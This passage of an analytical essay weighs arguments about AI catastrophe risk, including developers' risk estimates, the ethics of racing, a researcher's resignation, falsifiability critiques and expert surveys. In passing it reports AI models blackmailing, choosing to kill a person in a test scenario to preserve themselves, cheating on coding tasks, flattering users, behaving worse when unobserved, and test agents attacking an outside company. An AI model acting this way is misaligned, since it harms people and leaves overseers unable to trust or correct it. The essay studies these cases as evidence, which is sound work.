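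Christiano, a leading proponent of gradual correction, now thinks that it may not keep up. This view is consistent with believing that people learn from trial and error, because learning takes time and he expects to have very little of it. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

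### The developers' own numbers

One argument that building these systems is reckless rests on the developers' own risk estimates, not on a theory of how AI works. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares quote an interview in which Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. They compare this with bridges, which engineers generally design to have a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that limit, and a bridge collapse would not threaten civilisation.

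This argument works even if his estimate is wrong. A driver who believes his brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and still takes passengers, is reckless even if the brakes work. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that such figures may be nonsense. They also suspect that many executives don't fully believe what they say about extinction, because the executives show none of the horror one would expect. If so, those executives are less guilty of knowingly taking a risk, but that hardly makes them more fit to manage it.

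The argument reached a wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treated such a statement from a current employee as more shocking than a former employee's alarm.

Carlsmith writes in his essay on joining Anthropic that the medical and economic benefits of AI, though serious, do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He puts the risk of losing humanity's whole future in double digits. He thinks that even someone who is entirely selfish, or who cares only about people alive today, would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. Amodei, by contrast, stresses the lives that would be lost to delay.

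Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may develop superintelligence anyway. The comparison with bridges leaves this possibility out, since an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge prevents the harm it would cause. The developers' risk estimates cover all AI, including their rivals' systems, so a company could put the chance of disaster at 15% and also believe that shutting itself down would not lower it. To condemn the company, a critic has to show that its work adds to the danger.

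Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, reasoned in this way when an interviewer asked what would make him pause. Speaking only for himself, in remarks quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay, he said that no capability threshold would decide it. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he could not tell whether it wanted to, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and continue the race. This is a sensible way to think about consequences, but it allows a company to keep working on a system it suspects could take over the world if it expects nobody else to pause.

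### Because someone else would

The moral objection to building frontier AI applies even if the developers are right about their rivals. People who make this objection think a developer is responsible for the risk it imposes, whatever others would have done in its place, just as a chemist who sells nerve gas to a murderer is responsible even if another shop sells it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an excuse for building AI spreads through the industry. An OpenAI researcher may reason that OpenAI would carry on without them, and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. Everyone else can reason the same way, so each person has an incentive to contribute to a result that none of them wants. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons but later decided that AI development was happening with or without him and said, "I'd rather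 be a participant."

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in the extinction or disempowerment of humanity, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that. He does not think any private company should be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger. He thinks a wiser and more coordinated world would not allow any company to pursue superintelligence given what is known now. He also gives wanting "to be part of the action" as an example of a bad reason for building what others would build anyway.

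He went to work at Anthropic all the same, to help write Claude's Constitution. He gives several reasons in his essay:

- A frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot do as well, such as studying alarming behaviour in the strongest models and sharing credible evidence of danger. Anthropic seems to him unusually likely to do them.
- When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.
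- Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, a particular person's work there could still do good. He has the strong intuition that some safety researchers, Hubinger among them, are right to be there.
- Humanity needs both restraint on what companies build and progress in making AI safe. A pause is valuable partly because it buys time for safety research.

A critic could reply that the race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, and that Anthropic should do what it wants all the companies to do. Carlsmith answers that some competitors say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of a shared policy. That is a reasonable answer about those competitors, but the objection still applies to companies that might hold back if Anthropic did.

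These reasons don't fully answer the moral objection. A rule against endangering strangers is meant to apply even to people who expect good results from breaking it, and Carlsmith acknowledges that work which does good overall may still be impermissible. He relies on his intuition about particular colleagues and does not try to settle the moral theory. His case is also stronger for a safety researcher than for the company, because studying how Claude might go wrong is quite different from making the next Claude more powerful.

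Readers pressed Carlsmith on why he would accept shares in a company whose conduct he might have to oppose. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, particularly for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family, but said he might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of his own shares hardly affected his decisions, and a reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

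### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence able to improve itself. He said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

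Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon said staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027.

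Coxon was well placed to report what colleagues believed but less well placed to judge how Anthropic was run, because he had been there for only four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force the company to cut corners later. He also thought that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. It is hard to argue that he acted for money, since he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

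Two of Anthropic's safety leaders backed part of Coxon's account. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them. Hubinger's belief that Anthropic is doing its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, and both men still worked there.

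Fortune complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public frightened and unsure what to do. Coxon did urge researchers to call for different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway," but he did not say what those conditions should be.

Politicians had more specific proposals. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The resignation did not prompt the bill, because Sanders's office had already announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Representative Greg Casar of Texas was to sponsor it in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as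 the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that evaded the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. By early December 2026, Sanders's proposal had not become law.

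### Are the companies racing?

Coxon's testimony is most relevant to the complaint about conduct, which other evidence also supports. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 28 August, six days before releasing Astra, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

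The companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office has accused them in a letter of betraying those promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to scale up its models outstripped its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing any system whose critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would halt development at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. A company breaks such a promise only if the condition is met and it carries on. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks before releasing it, so whether it kept its promise depends on how good its safeguards were. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic dropped a commitment to hold back unilaterally. The public gets little protection from a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it would hurt its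 business.

Christiano makes a more practical criticism. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on training algorithms. He wants the companies to stop improving those algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. Constantin quotes his warning that the work behind a company's lead "could be quickly stolen", so a rival could race ahead if that company slowed down for safety. This weakens the common argument from developers that they need a lead in order to be careful. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, which suggests that the companies have more choice than they imply.

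The companies can point to Coxon's own statement that he saw no compromise on safety at Anthropic. Both companies also paused some work after the summer's incidents, and on 30 November Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. Their executives argue that stronger models usually follow users' intentions better, so capability and safety are not always in conflict, though they accept that stronger models can do more harm when they go wrong. This shows that the companies sometimes put safety first, but not that they would do so at great expense. Carlsmith is wary of any account of Anthropic's value that depends on it accepting crippling commercial costs. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

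### If the danger is only moderate

Yudkowsky and Soares's technical argument relies on the claim that one serious mistake would kill everyone. If superintelligence turned out to be controllable, and frontier AI carried a small but real chance of killing thousands of people, the argument would fail in that form, because people would survive their mistakes and correct them. Its point that tests in safe conditions may not predict behaviour in dangerous ones would still be useful to engineers.

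The argument from the developers' own risk estimates would still apply to their past decisions. Executives who went ahead while believing there was a 10% chance of catastrophe would have been reckless on their own estimate, or would at least have had to show that their work did not add to the danger. The argument would be much weaker against a developer who had lowered the estimate for good reasons, though even a 0.1% chance of disaster is a hundred times the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares cite for bridges.

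The moral objection would seldom apply if the danger were moderate. "Someone else would do it" would still be a poor excuse for endangering strangers, but developers would no longer need it. They could argue, as people do for cars and chemical plants, that the benefits outweigh a limited risk under public rules. Carlsmith rejects that defence only because he thinks the present risk is so high.

The criticism of developers' conduct would remain the strongest part of this case if the danger turned out to be moderate. Weak security, abandoned promises and rushed releases are wrong in any industry whose products can kill people, and outsiders can check for them without agreeing on the odds of extinction. A moderate danger would support inspections, security standards and penalties for breaking them, but would not by itself justify a permanent ban on superintelligence.

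## The case that the warnings cannot be tested

Some critics think warnings of an AI catastrophe are closer to prophecy than to science, because the people who issue them never say what would prove them wrong. These critics deny that people can know enough about the danger to act on it, which both cautious developers and those who call them reckless accept. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. A black swan would refute "all swans are white", for example, but nothing could refute a horoscope that predicts "a change in your affairs", because something always changes.

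### Stories of doom

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest version of the complaint. The three wrote the essay in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and published it on the website of Mechanize, an AI company they founded. It opens by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. Their interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

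Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI trained by anything like present methods will acquire goals alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they argue that a theory about training should predict something about the models companies have already trained. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

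Barnett and colleagues then examine the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, which includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4, models that chose to kill a person in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok, and extreme flattery from ChatGPT. They reply that people do all of these things, so the evidence fits the theory that AI has picked up human drives at least as well as the theory that its drives are alien. They add that such behaviour is rare.

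Barnett and colleagues' best point is that if bad behaviour supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and good behaviour is only an act, nothing a model does can count against it. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this shows little, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, which could be poisoned, though nobody should believe so without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would make them friendly, and then said their theory had always been compatible with both.

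Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter route. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down conversations on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. Their reconstruction of Andreessen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model.
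2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.
5. The arguments are therefore unfounded speculation.

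The language models supplied some of the connecting premises, including that the claim is extraordinary, so Andreessen might not accept every step as written.

The charge that the warnings contradict themselves is the weakest part of this case, because a system can understand exactly what its developers wanted and still pursue something else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers who find a way to maximise profit while respecting the letter of the law. The lawyers know what the law was meant to do, and their skill makes the loophole dangerous.

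The problem with Andreessen's second premise is that a claim that falls outside science may still be true and worth preparing for. Nobody can run a full nuclear war as an experiment, but governments plan for one, using what they know about individual bombs and burning cities.

### How far the objection reaches

Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that extinction is nearly certain. They accept that flattery and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, are real problems. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems.

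Many of the developers' warnings can be tested without a theory of how alien minds work. If a company thinks its model could help a novice make a pathogen, researchers can run controlled trials to measure how much it helps. If the company thinks its agents can break into computer networks, it can watch them try in a closed environment.

Amodei shares part of the complaint. In January 2026 he criticised "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and wrote that some prominent people had called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

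Still, the objection applies to some of what developers say. Their warnings about losing control of systems far more capable than today's rely partly on theory, just as Yudkowsky's do. Other statements are nearly impossible to refute because they claim so little. OpenAI calls a risk "plausible" if a causal pathway to severe harm is conceivable, which no experiment could disprove. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is reporting its own uncertainty. Amodei's January estimate of when powerful AI would arrive was compatible with almost any date.

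People who call the warnings untestable may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs its own answer: that no observation could count against the warnings, that nobody can test them before a disaster happens, or that they are too vague to test.

### Could any observation count against the warnings?

"AI will one day kill everyone" has no deadline, so no number of years without a catastrophe would refute it. A warning with a deadline, such as Christiano's 50% chance of a takeover within three years, can be checked against what happens by then.

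Suppose you think two views are equally likely. On one, the chance of a takeover within three years is 50%, and on the other it is zero. Three years pass at full speed without a takeover. The pessimistic view gave that outcome a 50% chance and the optimistic view gave it 100%, so your confidence in the pessimistic view should fall from a half to a third:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

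If the pessimistic view had predicted only a 10% chance of takeover in the first year, a year without one would lower your confidence in that view from 50% to about 47%. The absence of a disaster so far is therefore real but weak evidence against it. Waiting can't provide much evidence for the pessimistic view either, since nobody would be left to record a takeover that killed everyone.

Tests of existing models are more useful. The cookie comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because nobody trained the coworker through thousands of rounds of reward to appear generous. A suspicious colleague could also send the cookies to a laboratory, and the equivalent for AI is to check whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model so that it believed nobody was watching, it behaved worse. If it had behaved just as well, that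 would have been evidence against the theory that its good behaviour was an act.

Barnett and colleagues' alternative, that AI has human drives, is also hard to refute. People lie, cheat, flatter, blackmail and kill, so the theory can explain almost anything a model does. AI would not need alien drives to be dangerous, either. One reader pointed out in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also pose a high risk of disaster.

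The critics are right, though, that a theory deserves less credit for explaining events after they happen than for predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares would best answer the charge that their warnings can't be tested by naming some behaviour that would make them less worried, before the next generation of models arrives.

Some sceptics do test the theory. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, asked whether anyone had observed each step in the usual argument for extinction. In November 2025 he found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that had proved intractable. He concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term existential catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to argue, but it assumes that the theory has observable consequences, so a critic who uses it can't consistently claim that the theory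 is untestable.

El Louadi's claims have held up unevenly. He noted the absence of open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and the recursive self-improvement that alarmed Amodei in September 2026 does not qualify, because people still direct it. He also predicted continued "sub-exponential progress" driven by people, partly because he saw diminishing returns. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for AI models, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum, even if their abilities are growing faster than ever.

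### Testing before the disaster

Critics who say the worst warnings can't be tested in advance are largely right, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see whether it kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and their argument about the first critical try depends on this point.

But the claim that AI will stay safe is just as hard to test in advance. A single catastrophe would refute it, while no quiet period would refute the claim that AI will end in catastrophe. This difference is little help in practice, because the claim of safety would be refuted only after the disaster had happened.

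Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes safety as an evidence-of-absence problem, in which developers have to show that something will not happen. They cannot ethically "test to failure" if failure could devastate civilisation. Navaie would treat every safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

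Showing that failures are rare by testing alone takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing this by trials alone would take about three billion hours. Navaie cites the aviation figure as an analogy, not as a target for AI, because AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failures that make such a target meaningful.

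The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a model can recognise tests and behave better in them, even three billion successful trials could be misleading.

People who accept all this still disagree about who has to prove what. Bengio argues that the stakes are high and the basic case for danger is compelling, so people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He thinks many reassuring arguments are only intuitions. Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those issuing the warnings because he thinks their claim is extraordinary.

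Applying either rule means assuming part of the answer. Bengio's works only if the basic case is compelling, since otherwise anyone could block a technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster. Andreessen's works only if it would be extraordinary for machines more capable than people to escape human control, which is what the two sides dispute.

A better approach is to judge a theory by what it predicts about weaker systems. Engineers can't test a dam against a flood larger than any on record, but they can check whether their equations get ordinary floods right. Yudkowsky made several claims that can be checked this way in his 2023 conversation with Fridman. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct them, he said that companies were training AI on computers connected to the internet. On their reading, he also said that a system that understood its surroundings and could find security flaws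 would exploit them rather than ask people for help, because asking would be slow and might alert people.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, behaved partly as he predicted. But Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that they did so during a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers turned off. (These are programs that detect and block dangerous activity.)

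Many people who don't expect extinction would also have predicted this behaviour, because training rewards high scores. The incident is therefore good evidence against the view that AI would never attack unapproved targets, but it does little to show whether Yudkowsky or a more moderate pessimist is right. The later steps in his argument, in which an escaped AI secretly improves itself until it can kill everyone, remain untested.

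Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguing from logic because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. That is a fair criticism of sceptics who ask for evidence without saying what they would accept. But logic alone can't settle the matter, because the extinction argument depends on premises about how training shapes a model's goals, and those need evidence.

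### Too vague to test

A warning can have a date and still be vague. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The article appeared on 12 September 2026, so the window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei said the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he did not predict that such an attack would happen, or that it would kill anyone.

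Sabin asked security experts what they thought of it. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought a takeover of the whole internet was nearly impossible because it consists of many separate networks and technologies. She said it was more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched, and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to explain how the concept would become reality.

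Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, pointed out that a traditional botnet costs little to run because it uses other people's devices, but a swarm of AI agents also needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut attackers off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves.

Others found the scale of the damage believable. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The experts' strongest doubts were about taking over "the entire internet", which goes well beyond enormous damage.

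Amodei could make the forecast testable by saying what share of connected machines the swarm would have to control, for how long, and against what defences. Evaluators could then test agents on an isolated copy of a large network. Without these details, both sides could claim in September 2027 that they had been right. A year without an attack would not show that the agents could not carry one out, and Amodei's supporters might treat any serious computer worm as confirmation.

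Vagueness is usually easier to fix than the other two problems. Truong and colleagues found that podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes, especially whether designers can anticipate how a complex system will behave. The guests rarely disagreed about moral values.

Truong and colleagues trace the dispute between two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems can contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Researchers can study the first two by measuring the pace of progress and setting AI systems against each other in experiments. The third is harder to study because past technologies offer few cases to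 learn from.

### Claims that people can check

The claims below are specific enough that evidence could support or weaken them, but several would need more precise wording to settle an argument. One refers to scaling laws, the regular improvement developers see as they train models with more computing power and data.

| Claim | Who and when | What would count against it | Position in early December 2026 |
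|---|---|---|---|
| A swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Amodei, September 2026 | Realistic tests by September 2027 in which the best agents cannot seize and hold large numbers of machines | Open until March to September 2027 |
| Powerful AI is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Amodei, June 2026 | Scaling laws hold until mid-2028 but no such system appears | Open |
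| Superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if companies do not slow down | Christiano, November 2026 | No superintelligence by November 2027, though this would be weak evidence | Open |
| An AI that can find security flaws will exploit them instead of asking people for help | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Capable agents leave such flaws alone even when using them would help | Partly supported by the Hugging Face incident |
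| Language models give no meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond search engines and libraries | LeCun, 2024 | Trials in which people with AI do clearly better than people with the internet | Testable now, through controlled trials |
| Nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in AI | El Louadi, November 2025 | AI systems build better successors with little human direction | Weakened, since AI now speeds up AI research, but people still direct it |
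| Developers can keep making AI safer by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them | Barnett and colleagues, November 2025 | Serious misbehaviour grows with capability despite the fixes | Disputed, since models follow instructions better but agents have attacked outside systems |

A single result can't refute a probability. If Christiano gives something a one-in-three chance and it doesn't happen, he may still have been right. Judging a forecaster takes many predictions, which are well calibrated if about a third of the events given a one-in-three chance happen, and about a tenth of those given a 10% chance. Developers and their critics could build track records by regularly publishing predictions about the next few months. A good record would justify some trust in their judgement, though less on extinction than on the kinds of events they had already predicted.

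### What the surveys asked

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the results show how much the wording of a question can matter. The median answer was 5% when they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when they asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

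The second question describes only one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability cannot be higher. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Many respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind, and changing a few words doubled the median.

Another problem is that only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. The survey would exaggerate concern in the field if worried researchers were more likely to answer, and understate it if they were too busy or too discouraged to answer. A larger sample wouldn't remove such a bias. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence of what the average researcher thinks. It is weaker still as evidence of the true probability of extinction, because expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an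 expert in forecasting disasters.

Experts who study AI risk gave higher figures for broader harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

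Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to about 12%.

Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert could therefore give a high figure while expecting an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody, so these figures are not probabilities of mass death. An attack that killed 5,000 people would not meet the study's threshold for deaths, which is 20,000 times the figure of 50 in California's law.

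The definition probably explains part of the gap between this study and earlier forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in those tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events such as 800 million deaths. The 21.5% figure is about sixty times the highest of these. The experts in the Delphi study also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and people who choose to study a danger may take it more seriously than others do.

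Combining the 18 figures of at least 10% also wouldn't show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks overlap and one disaster could set off others. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures this way, and they did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

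### Comparing individual estimates

Individual estimates are even harder to compare, although people often list them together as p(doom). Amodei's 10 to 25% has no time limit and covers any civilisation-scale catastrophe, which could include a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade, and Christiano's roughly 50% is for an AI takeover, which people could survive.

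Averaging these estimates would be like averaging one person's chance of ever having a car accident with another's chance of dying in one this year. Even if each estimate were well founded, the average would not be the probability of any particular event.

### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways of supporting a probability. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other events are similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts using the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they see no reason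 for governments to treat one person's judgement as a measurement.

They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at forecasting extinction. People who predict elections well have had many chances to learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting the end of humanity. Even with a long record, it would be hard to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 1% from one who is right to say 0.01%, because in both cases the event would almost never happen.

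The estimates do vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%, about eight times lower. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 3%, or any other single figure, as an established fact. But their argument undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 25%. If a government leaves AI unregulated because nobody can prove the danger, it is relying on an equally unproven judgement that the danger is small enough to accept.

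Policymakers can also look for measures that make sense across the whole range of estimates. With a world population of about eight billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means about 240 million. Cheap precautions such as outside testing and better security would be worthwhile in either case if they reduced the risk even slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that do not depend on a precise estimate.

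This reasoning works only if there is some independent reason to take the threat seriously. Multiplying eight billion people by a one-in-100,000 chance gives an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, but anyone can invent a threat with a probability that small. The case for drastic measures also depends much more on the exact figure. Someone who expects AI to save many lives might consider a permanent ban on superintelligence sensible if the risk is 3% but excessive if it is 0.38%, and surveys can't establish which estimate is right.

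Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against narrower warnings about mass casualties. Researchers can count how often novices complete a laboratory task with and without AI, and how often AI agents break out of a test environment. Those results give policymakers measurements of some steps toward an attack that kills thousands of people, but not the probability of such an attack.

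## The case that the warnings serve the companies

When people can't test a warning themselves, they tend to ask what the person giving it stands to gain, and AI executives stand to gain a great deal. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. About ten weeks earlier, its chief executive had urged the whole industry to slow down for safety. Critics find this suspicious. They make at least five separate charges, and each implies something different about how the companies ought to behave.

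### Five charges

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that investors in the most valuable companies in history expect the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A warning can be both true and good advertising, and he thinks this one helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. If he is right, we would expect companies to emphasize the danger to customers and investors, and those customers and investors to respond by buying.

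Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this complaint to the Associated Press and gave the example of military AI, which she said is already killing people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) calls the subject "highly convenient" for executives, regardless of what they believe. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and two colleagues argued that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces use AI to find targets. If these critics are right, we would expect companies to bring up extinction when criticism of present harms is growing, and to say little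 about those harms.

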